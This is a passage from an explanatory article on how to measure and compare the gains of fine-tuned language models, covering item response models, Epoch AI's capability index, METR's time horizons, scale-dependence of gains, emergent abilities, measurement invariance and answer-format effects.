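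The procedure assumes that the items work the same way for the fine-tuned model as for the models in the calibration. That may be false, for example because different questions can be easy for different families of models. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against the average probability of the correct answer in one subject, the models derived from Mistral, a French company's open model, mostly formed a separate band.

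The reference models may also differ from one another mainly in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that abilities estimated from benchmark results often stand in for the number of parameters in a model. Items that larger models tend to get right would then have high discriminations, and other items would have low ones. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the number of parameters. If it gave a model a skill only weakly related to size, the ability estimate could miss most of the improvement.

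Differences in the testing procedure can have a similar effect. Takayama and Shimizu had records for 22 models from both Hugging Face's first leaderboard and HELM. Even with the item values held fixed, the HELM records tended to give higher ability estimates. Hugging Face recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option, while HELM recorded whether the model's answer was right. A model that always gives the correct option a probability of 60% averages 0.6 by the first method and 1 by the second. An evaluator who took the score before training from one source and the score after training from the other would count this difference as part of the gain.

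Zhu's study illustrates how much the choice of calibration items can matter. Zhu used ten benchmarks to connect older and newer models on one scale. Of the nine that could be tested, six worked differently for models released in different years. This could be because newer models had seen the questions in training, though models from different years also differ in other ways. When Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six, the order of 496 models stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them changed. A rise of one standard deviation in capability went with a rise in the logarithm of the price of 1.00 on the original scale and 0.48 on the new one.

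When Zhu used the capability estimates as given, the estimated yearly decline in prices for a fixed level of capability shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 log units. Under the method chosen before the study began, it shrank by less, and the change could have been due to chance. Even so, a near-perfect rank correlation is weak support for a claim about gains, because it measures only whether two sets of scores have the same order, and a gain is a difference between scores.

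### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses an item response model to compare language models across many tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and comes from a paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each benchmark plays the part of an item, and the proportion correct takes the place of a right or wrong answer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α as

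expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the two-parameter formula with different letters. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles).

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

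The same rise of 10 ECI points corresponds to a gain of 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on the other benchmark. An average of raw gains over the two therefore mostly reflects the gain on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI first fits the scale with an arbitrary origin and unit, then adjusts it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. These two scores are fixed by definition, so they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error describes its position relative to them.

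A developer could score a fine-tuned model the way Epoch AI scores models in separate fields such as mathematics. As *Domain-specific ECI* describes, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index fixed and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using the mathematics benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better in mathematics than its overall level would suggest.

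But these scores can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than other subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every field, so they differ by 20 points even if the real advance in mathematics was twice the advance elsewhere. The general index (ECI) may barely change when a model is fine-tuned for one job. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

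Outsiders can't check the fit question by question either, because Epoch AI publishes only a total for each benchmark, as Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Messier*. They collected 923,158 records of individual tasks from 30 benchmarks and built their own capability scores. Their ranking of models agreed reasonably well with the ECI's, with a correlation of 0.84, but comparing rankings doesn't test the distances between models' scores.

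### Gains across versions of an index

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so new results can shift the score of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two anchor values, and it has already changed the scale once. Gregory Lewis notes in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that GPT-5 originally had an ECI of 2.7.

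Scores of 2.7 and 150 are obviously on different scales, but smaller revisions are easier to miss. Suppose a model scores 140 before fine-tuning and 145 after it on the same version of the index. Later results then widen the estimated distance between the two anchor models by 10%, with everything else unchanged. Each ECI point now covers more capability, so the two scores become 139.1 and 143.6. The gain was 5 points on the old version and is 4.5 on the new one. Subtracting the old 140 from the new 143.6 gives 3.6, which is not the gain on either version. It is safer to recalculate both scores on the same version and state which version was used.

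### METR's time horizon

ECI points are hard to picture. METR, a research non-profit, instead expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method and reanalyses METR's data, which cover 26 language models and 228 software tasks. METR timed software engineers on each task, typically with about four attempts, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the 29% of tasks without valid timings, it used an expert's estimate.

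METR then fits a logistic curve for each language model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which P is one half, or 2^(α/β) minutes. If β is 1, a model with an α of 6 has a horizon of 64 minutes and one with an α of 7 has a horizon of 128 minutes. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes.

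The curve treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes a person. The line was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were not much harder for the language models than tasks that take a few minutes.

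A small improvement in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from one end of this range to the other. Suppose each doubling of task length normally adds 1 unit of difficulty but adds only 0.2 units in the flat region. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 would take 0.7 units of ability, and raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take 3.3 units. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. These figures are invented, but Nguyen and Fithian also conclude from the real data that the first increase is much easier than the second.

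They tested their curves by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Both of their statistical models beat a version of METR's method in which all language models share the same β, which METR's research had found more accurate than its original method, on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from language models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's published margins of error. For most individual language models, the difference in accuracy was too small to be sure of.

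Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After a linear rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be a better guide to ability than to the length of task a model can handle. If a fine-tuned model's horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15, its developer should be wary of claiming that it can do tasks nearly four times as long, because its chances of success may have changed little at any length.

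The current tasks take people up to about 30 hours. For longer tasks, difficulty may not keep rising by the same amount with each doubling of task length.

### Whether ability scales have equal units

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear and says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, found that the median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points behind the best one available at the time. It describes this gap as about 1.3 times the 7.9-point distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison requires a point to represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale, but it doesn't depend on where Epoch AI put the anchors.

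A good fit to the data can't establish that. Take the two-parameter model and replace each ability θ with E = e^θ and each difficulty b with F = e^b. The formula becomes

P = E^a / (E^a + F^a)

The version of the model written in E gives exactly the same probability for every answer as the version in θ, so no set of test results could favour one over the other. On the test with easy and hard items, A gained slightly more than B in θ, but in E, A goes from 1 to 2.5 and B from 30 to 68, so B gains about 25 times as much.

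The ECI and METR's time horizon differ in much the same way. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that held exactly, two successive 5-point gains could take the horizon from one hour to two and then from two hours to four, so the second gain would be twice the first when measured in hours. Lewis argues that the steady line on one chart and the steep curve on the other show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. Lewis adds that if minutes were the true unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

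Lewis also questions the logistic curve. Epoch AI chose it by convention, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well while spacing the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall trend, because the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. The more serious assumption is that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

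The best-known defence of equal units comes from supporters of the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination. A 1-unit difference in ability between two test-takers then produces the same difference in their log-odds of a correct answer on every item. Supporters argue that measurement requires this, because the comparison does not depend on which items the test-makers chose. They therefore regard differences in ability as real quantities, provided the data fit the model, and would rather remove a badly fitting item than add a parameter to accommodate it.

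The argument has some force because it treats equal units as a claim that data can contradict. The ECI doesn't meet the condition, because its benchmarks have different slopes. A 10-point lead on the ECI corresponds to a lead of 0.8 in log-odds on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI. METR's tasks may come closer to meeting it, since the shared slope predicted results better than separate slopes for each language model. However, that comparison doesn't test whether every task has the same discrimination.

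Even a perfect fit to the Rasch model wouldn't determine whether to compare abilities by their differences or their ratios. The difference between two abilities is the same on every item, and after exponentiation their ratio is too. The data can therefore support the claim that comparisons don't depend on the choice of items, but the analyst still has to choose how to express them. Ballou's factory example has the same ambiguity, because one measure of productivity is the logarithm of the other.

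The unit of ability in the Rasch model has a definite meaning, because equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success on any item by the same factor. On the test with easy and hard items, training multiplied A's odds on each item by about 2.5 and B's by about 2.2. An evaluator can check this against the answers for each group of items without claiming that A acquired more skill.

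## Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Some conclusions hold on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order, so an evaluator can draw them without knowing which scale has equal units. Others depend on the choice of scale, and the evaluator can tell the two kinds apart from the raw scores alone.

### The direction of a change

A scale is order-preserving if a higher raw score always gets a higher scaled score. Percentages, unclipped chance-corrected scores and the log-odds of the total are order-preserving. Model A rose from 50% to 60%, so it improved on every such scale. A model whose total stayed the same has a gain of zero on all of them. Clipping scores at the guessing rate can reduce a rise to zero but can't turn it into a fall.

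This guarantee covers only scales calculated from the total score on one test. An ability estimate that gives some items more weight than others isn't a function of the total, and it can fall when the total rises. If each of the 20 items that A newly got wrong counted four times as much as each of the 60 it newly got right, A would have gained 60 units and lost 80.

### When one gain is larger on every scale

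Suppose that one model rises from a to b and another from c to d on the same test, and let f be any order-preserving scale. The first gain minus the second is

[f(b) − f(a)] − [f(d) − f(c)] = [f(c) − f(a)] + [f(b) − f(d)]

If the range from a to b contains the range from c to d, then a is no higher than c and b is no lower than d. Every order-preserving scale keeps these orderings, so the gain from a to b is larger than the gain from c to d on all such scales, unless the two ranges are identical.

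One gain exceeds a second on every scale only if the first gain's range contains the second's. Otherwise, part of the second range lies outside the first. Suppose a scale turns each point in that part into M points and leaves every other point unchanged. Raising M increases the second gain without limit and doesn't affect the first, so the second gain is larger when M is large enough.

A model gained at least as much as another on every scale only if it started no higher and finished no lower. The ranges of A (50% to 60%) and B (90% to 95%) don't overlap, so which of them gained more depends on the scale.

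The result also covers relative change and normalised gain, although neither is a difference between two scaled scores. If s is the proportion correct, relative change ranks improvements in the same order as the rise in ln s, and normalised gain with a ceiling of 100% ranks them in the same order as the rise in −ln(1 − s). Both logarithmic scales preserve the order of scores.

Psychologists know this as a problem of interactions, in which the effect of one factor (here, training) depends on another (the model). Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that a result in response probabilities matters only for what it reveals about an underlying process, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, restate his conclusion that rescaling can remove any interaction except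 a crossover. A crossover occurs when a model that starts with a lower score overtakes one that starts higher, or when one model improves and the other gets worse. They suspected that experimental psychologists had largely forgotten the distinction between removable and non-removable interactions.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by training two copies of the same model with different methods. Both copies start from the same score, so the one with the higher final score gained more on every scale. The ratio of the two gains still depends on the scale.

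Economists have reached a similar conclusion about estimates of a policy's effect. They often subtract the change in a group the policy didn't affect from the change in a group it did, which assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that this assumption holds on every order-preserving scale essentially only if the population divides into two parts. In one part, chance in effect decides who is subject to the policy, and in the other, the distribution of outcomes without the policy stays the same over time. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), most real applications probably fail this condition. Two copies of one model meet the condition by design, but a fine-tuned model and an unrelated model released in the same period don't.

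### Averages over several tests

An average over several tests can depend on the scale even when the starting model is the same. Suppose a developer tries methods X and Y on copies of one model and gives each copy two tests.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 50% to 60% | 50% to 52% |
| Second test | 90% to 90% | 90% to 95% |
| Mean gain in percentage points | 5 | 3.5 |
| Mean normalised gain | 10% | 27% |
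| Mean gain in log-odds | 0.20 | 0.41 |

X is better on the first test and Y is better on the second, whichever scale is used. X finishes 8 points ahead on the first test and 5 points behind on the second, so the average favours Y only if a point on the second test counts more than 1.6 times as much as a point on the first. Averaging percentage points counts them equally, which favours X. Averaging normalised gains counts a point on the second test five times as much, because the headroom is 50 points on the first test and 10 on the second, and this favours Y.

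*Ordinal data* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, illustrates the difficulty with medical outcomes. A death is worse than a heart attack, but that order doesn't determine whether a death is worse than five heart attacks, or fifty. Someone has to decide on a trade-off, and the developer can avoid this only if one method scores at least as high as the other on every test and higher on at least one.

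### How much the scale matters in school research

Averages over pupils raise the same problem, and education researchers have measured how much difference the scale makes. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) asked whether the reading gap between black and white American children widens between kindergarten and third grade. Using two large surveys, they measured the gap in each grade as the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by that grade's standard deviation.

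Bond and Lang used a computer program to search for the order-preserving scales on which the gap grew least and most. For 11,414 children from the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K), they converted the published scores with a sixth-degree polynomial. The program varied the polynomial's coefficients and rejected any version that changed the order of the scores. For the CNLSY, a survey of the children of women in an earlier study, the program chose the value of each possible score separately. Bond and Lang also looked for scales that maximised the correlation between an earlier test and a later one, because they reasoned that a good scale should help predict later performance.

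| Scale | Gap in ECLS-K, kindergarten to third grade | Gap in CNLSY, kindergarten to third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.61 |
| Least growth | 0.46 to 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.11 to 0.75 | 0.12 to 0.64 |
| Highest correlation between tests | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.24 to 0.19 |

On the published scales, the gap grows substantially in both surveys. On other scales, it hardly changes in the first survey and nearly disappears in the second. On the most predictive scale, the gap grows in one survey and shrinks slightly in the other, so using that scale doesn't settle whether the gap grows. In the second survey, that scale raised the correlation only from 0.32 to 0.35, which is a weak reason to prefer it.

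Yi Chang (2021), in *Test scores' robustness to scaling*, found that the original program standardised the scores in each period separately, which could itself enlarge or shrink the measured growth. Yi Chang's version standardises both periods together. It also repeats the search from many random starting points (1,000 by default), because a single search can stop at a local optimum.

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, Nielsen (2015) placed all scores between 0 and 1 and assumed that the true scale differs from the published one by at most k at any score. For each k, he found the scale within that limit that would change the result most. The figures below come from two national surveys of American pupils, tested in 1990 and 2002.

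| Result | Smallest k that reverses it |
|---|---|
| Black–white gap in mathematics, 1990 | 0.34 |
| Black–white gap in mathematics, 2002 | none |
| Change in the black–white mathematics gap | 0.29 |
| Change in the mathematics gap between high- and low-income pupils | 0.10 |
| Change in the reading gap between high- and low-income pupils | 0.04 |

Nielsen concludes that gaps at one date are robust and changes in gaps usually aren't. For a gap at one date, the same group is ahead on every scale if it has at least as large a share of its members above every possible score. A change in a gap compares two differences at different places on the scale, as the comparison of A with B does. The change in the black–white mathematics gap is a possible exception at 0.29, but the figure falls to about 0.06 when each survey's scores are standardised separately, as is common in this research. The paper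 is marked as preliminary, and the values of k don't account for sampling error.

A gap narrows on every scale if, at every point in the two groups' distributions, the higher group's scores have not risen and the lower group's have not fallen. This is the containment condition applied to whole distributions. *The Income–Achievement Gap and Adult Outcome Inequality* (Nielsen, 2025) found that the reading gap between American pupils from high- and low-income homes narrowed unambiguously between 1980 and 1997, while the change in mathematics was ambiguous. According to the paper's 2015 version, the usual methods had found no change in the income gap over that period. A method that uses only the order of scores can therefore reveal a change that the usual methods miss.

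### Searching for the extremes in a fine-tuning comparison

The same kind of search works for fine-tuned models, and comparing two of them takes only arithmetic. The evaluator first removes any part of the score range that both gains cover, since it adds the same amount to each. Model A gains 10 points, from 50% to 60%, and model B gains 5, from 90% to 95%, so there is no overlap to remove. B's gain is larger on any scale where a point in its range counts, on average, for more than twice as much as a point in A's.

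A gained twice as many raw points as B. If the evaluator decides that no point on the test can be worth more than m times any other, the ratio of A's scaled gain to B's is between 2/m and 2m. With m at 1.5, A gained between 1.3 and 3 times as much as B, so A is ahead on every permitted scale. With m at 4, the ratio is between 0.5 and 8, so either model may be ahead. In log-odds, B's points are worth 3.7 times as much as A's on average, which puts B ahead.

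The comparison is very fragile by Nielsen's method. If each of the four scores moves by 1.25 percentage points (k = 0.0125), A can go from 51.25 to 58.75 and B from 88.75 to 96.25. Both gains are then 7.5 points, and any larger movement in the same directions makes B's gain larger than A's.

If a third model, C, rises from 56% to 64%, it shares the range from 56% to 60% with A. The comparison then depends on A's 6 points between 50% and 56% and C's 4 points between 60% and 64%. C gained more only if each of its 4 points is worth, on average, over 1.5 times as much as each of A's 6. In log-odds, the ratio is about 1.06. The conclusion that A gained more isn't strictly scale-free, because neither range contains the other, but only a scale much less even than log-odds in the middle of the test would reverse it.

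To compare average gains over many models, the evaluator can split the score range at every starting and final score. A program then varies the value of a point in each interval, within the permitted limit, to find the largest and smallest possible differences between the averages. If both differences favour the same training method, the conclusion holds on every scale within the limit.

### Measures based on rank

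Statistics that use only the order of the scores give the same result on every order-preserving scale. In *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples*, Ho and Haertel (2006) recommended these statistics for comparing tests whose scales differ, and used them to compare the score gap between Hispanic and white pupils in California across four testing programmes over seven years.

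Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, explain two of these measures. One is the probability P that a randomly chosen member of one group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other. The second converts P into units that resemble Cohen's d:

V = √2 Φ⁻¹(P)

Φ⁻¹(P) is the z-score with a proportion P of the normal curve below it. V is 0 when P is 50% and about 1 when P is 76%. V equals Cohen's d when both groups' scores are normally distributed. Rescaling the scores doesn't change V, but plausible rescalings can change d by more than 0.10.

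Rank-based measures work well for comparing two training methods when each is repeated many times from the same starting model. P is then the chance that a run of the first method beats a run of the second. These measures are less useful for comparing the gains of A and B. With the run-to-run spread assumed earlier (2 points for A and 0.5 for B), almost every fine-tuned copy of either model beats the original. P is therefore close to 100% for both, which shows that training helped but not which model it helped more.

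Bond and Lang also show that a constant rank-based gap can hide a value judgement. Suppose a test has five possible scores, a to e. Three white children score a, c and e, and three black children score a, a and b. A year later the white children score b, d and e, and the black children score b, b and c. Every rank comparison between the groups is unchanged. But one white child moved from a to b and another from c to d, while two black children moved from a to b and the third from b to c. The achievement gap is unchanged only if the step from c to d is worth as much as the steps from a to b and from b to c combined.

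### Sudden abilities in large models

The choice of scoring scale was central to a dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's examples, scores stayed near the guessing rate over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

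Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens (the units of text a model produces), and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is that probability raised to the tenth power.

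| Accuracy on each token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

A steady rise in the top row becomes a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb in the bottom row. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the sharp jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics that give no credit for nearly correct answers.

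The containment result explains why steepness alone couldn't settle the question. A sudden rise is one where a late gain was larger than an earlier one. The two gains cover different parts of the score range, so some order-preserving scale makes them equal. Wei replied in a blog post that people often care about the metric that gives no partial credit, since a sum with one wrong digit is a wrong answer. That is a good reason to report the share of fully correct answers, but it doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the model.

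A score that doesn't move at all is stronger evidence, because a gain of zero is zero on every scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance on several tasks stayed at chance until the model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with metrics that give partial credit. But a short test can make a slow rise look flat. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that small models scored above chance on arithmetic when the test had enough questions.

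Random variation between training runs, as well as the choice of metric, can make scores appear to jump with scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of the same model from different random starting points. On some tasks the copies split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and the proportion in each changed gradually as model size increased. A curve drawn from one copy per size could therefore jump even though the odds of success had changed smoothly. A 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci found that researchers still defined emergence inconsistently. Lewis's 2026 comparison of the ECI with METR's time horizon extends the point about metrics to overall progress. Marking rules explain many reported jumps, but whether they explain a particular one has to be tested on that task.

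### Whether every scale deserves a hearing

The containment result allows any order-preserving scale, including one on which a single point near 95% outweighs the rest of the test. Nielsen objects to giving such scales the same weight as others. If three pupils score 1000, 1500 and 1510 on the SAT, the second is surely closer to the third than to the first, even if nobody knows the exact ratio of the two gaps. Bond and Lang likewise thought the step-like scales from their unrestricted search were probably implausible, and focused more on smooth ones.

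But strange-looking scales are sometimes right. Nielsen gives the example of testing how many of the 33 Russian letters someone knows. Each letter is one more item learned, but someone who wants to read needs all of them, so the last letter may be worth more than the previous ten. Bond and Lang add that earnings and wealth are very unevenly distributed, so an uneven distribution of ability isn't absurd.

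The objection holds for A and C, because their order reverses only on a scale that would be hard to defend in the middle of a test. It fails for A and B, because percentage points and log-odds are both commonly used and put A and B in opposite orders.

A researcher can narrow the choice of scale by tying scores to an outcome that matters. Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each score in each grade with the average education that children with that score eventually completed. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school. In a 2013 draft, they said that excessive measurement error in the early grades explained the growth in the gap reported by earlier studies. The result is definite, but it depends on using education as the outcome. A researcher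 who used income instead would still have to choose between dollars and the logarithm of dollars.

For A and B, we could choose the outcome to compare based on the job the models will do. If each question stands alone and all errors are equally serious, fine-tuning A prevents 10 errors in every 100 questions and fine-tuning B prevents 5. If the job requires getting ten steps in a row right, and errors are independent, A's success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and B's from 35% to 60%.

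## When fine-tuning or safety training changes what the test measures

All the scales discussed so far are calculated from the same marks, so converting to another scale can't correct the comparison if training changes how a model earns those marks. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, but in a format the marking program can't read. If fine-tuning corrects only the format, the model's score rises even though its ability to answer the question hasn't improved.

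### Measurement invariance

A before-and-after comparison assumes measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to the measured ability in the same way before and after training. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition, which comes from the psychologist William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

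X stands for a test-taker's answers, ξ for their ability, g for the group they belong to, and F for the probability distribution of the answers. Among test-takers with equal ability, this distribution is the same in every group. For fine-tuning, the two groups are the original model and the fine-tuned model.

Researchers often check the condition with a simpler, linear model of each item:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

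Here αᵢ is the item's starting level, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on ability, and εᵢ is random error. A weak form of invariance requires only that λᵢ stays the same. This isn't enough for measuring gains, because if training raised αᵢ by 0.1 on every item, the score would rise by 10 points with no change in ability.

Sühr and colleagues mainly object to giving language models tests designed for people, but they see the same problem in comparisons between models. MMLU, the general knowledge test, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A 10-point improvement therefore adds about 176 correct answers in law but only about 30 in chemistry. They see no reason in advance to treat law as the better sign of general intelligence.

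An evaluator can test for invariance by checking whether some items became easier or harder than the overall change predicts. Suppose all 400 items on the test are equally difficult and 100 of them require a calculation. Model A gets half of each kind right before training. If its overall score rises to 60% after training, the evaluator would expect 60 right answers on the calculation items and 180 on the rest.

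| | Right before | Predicted after | Right after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 calculation items | 50 | 60 | 80 | +1.39 |
| 300 other items | 150 | 180 | 160 | +0.13 |

Chance would typically change the number of correct calculations by about 5, so a surplus of 20 is strong evidence against invariance. A single model gives only one pair of answers per item, so the evaluator has to choose the groups of items beforehand or collect results from many fine-tuned models.

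A's score on the other 300 items was 20 below the prediction, but those items didn't get harder. They only look harder because the gain on the calculation items raised the overall gain used for the prediction. The check therefore shows that the relative difficulty of the two groups changed, but not which group training affected or why. A may have learned to calculate, which is a real but narrow gain, or to round its answers the way the answer key does.

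Psychologists call the standard version of this check differential item functioning. It compares test-takers from different groups who have the same ability, so it needs a trustworthy way to match them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of a benchmark in several languages. It avoids the method because the language of a test affects how well models do overall, which makes matching hard to trust. According to the paper, nobody appears to have systematically tested language-model benchmarks for invariance across languages. Matching is also difficult after fine-tuning, because the ability estimate comes from the same answers that the training may have distorted.

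The check cannot detect a change that makes every item easier by the same amount. An item response model predicts the same answers whether every item's difficulty falls by 0.5 or the fine-tuned model's ability rises by 0.5. Detecting such a change requires an experiment in which the evaluator varies the test.

### Learning the answer format

Most multiple-choice tests label the options with letters and require the letter of the right one. A model may be able to produce the answer "Paris" but unable to match it to the letter B. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, measured how much this matters for OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on questions from SciQ (science) and SWAG (common sense), teaching it to reply with a letter. They then tested it on up to 1,000 questions from each of several other datasets.

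For comparison, they also scored the untrained model without using answer letters. The program calculates how likely the model is to write out each option in full and counts the most likely one as the model's answer.

| Test | Random guessing | Letters, before training | Full text, before training | Letters, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25.0 | 24.7 | 46.1 | 57.9 |
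| HellaSwag (common sense) | 25.0 | 24.6 | 39.8 | 51.0 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 53.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50.0 | 51.6 | 73.4 | 62.4 |
| CopyColors (format only, four options) | 25.0 | 31.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

When it had to answer with letters, the untrained model scored close to chance on every test except CopyColors, where it did slightly better. Correcting its ARC-Easy score for guessing would imply that it knew no school science, yet it scored 46.1% on the same test when the full text of each option was scored instead. Changing the answer format would therefore have produced about 21 of the 33 points it gained on ARC-Easy, without any training. The other 12 could be science learned from SciQ, or they could reflect faults in full-text scoring, which penalises a correct option with unusual wording.

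Teaching the format first doesn't give one definitive score either. OLMo-1B got 58.3% on ARC-Easy after practising on SciQ alone and 35.3% after practising on SWAG alone. On PIQA, it did better with full-text scoring than after any of the format training. Bunn and colleagues developed the method to compare copies of a model saved during pre-training, where it has a clear advantage. Across ten copies, scores after format training rose steadily on ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, while the other methods gave flat or erratic results.

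Format also affects scores on tests with free answers, because a program marks them. Until early 2025, Hugging Face's leaderboard included 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of school and university mathematics problems. A model had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The program converted the answer into a symbolic expression and compared it with the key. It missed many correct answers that models had introduced with different wording, misread sets and matrices, and didn't accept 0.333333 for 1/3.

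Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems, when the company re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models with a better marking program. The average rise in algebra was 8.27 points, and a few models gained nearly 90 points on an algebra section. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box, which the old program couldn't read. The top four places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but some models rose 200 places or more.

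An average correction of 4.66 points would hardly affect gains if every model had received it equally, but fine-tuning often changes how a model writes its answers. Suppose a model solves 40% of the problems both before and after training, but learns from the training data to box half of its answers. Under the old program, its score would fall from 40% to 20%. If the model had instead boxed all its answers before training and then learned to use the required sentence, its score would rise from 0% to 40%.

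Strict marking can be the better choice when other software has to read the answers, because a model that ignores the required format fails at part of its job. Hugging Face calls the strict marking a problem for people who want to know how good a model is at mathematics. Marking the same saved answers both ways separates mathematical skill from the ability to follow the format, and takes much less computing than testing the model again.

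### Practice on the test's kind of task

A developer can raise a score without leaking any test questions by training the model on similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider this practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons. They tested 56 pretrained models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fitted the equation

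A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is pre-training computation, cₑ is the point where scores start to rise above the guessing rate r, and ε is random error. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pre-training computation. The researchers chose that date because developers began reporting practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pre-training in late 2023.

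They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and retested them. In another experiment, they gave practice data to only some of the older models to see whether this would create a similar advantage.

| Comparison | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' advantage over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
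| The same after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of older models given practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After practice, being new no longer gave a model an advantage. Models with more pre-training computation still scored higher, and the equation fitted even more closely than before.

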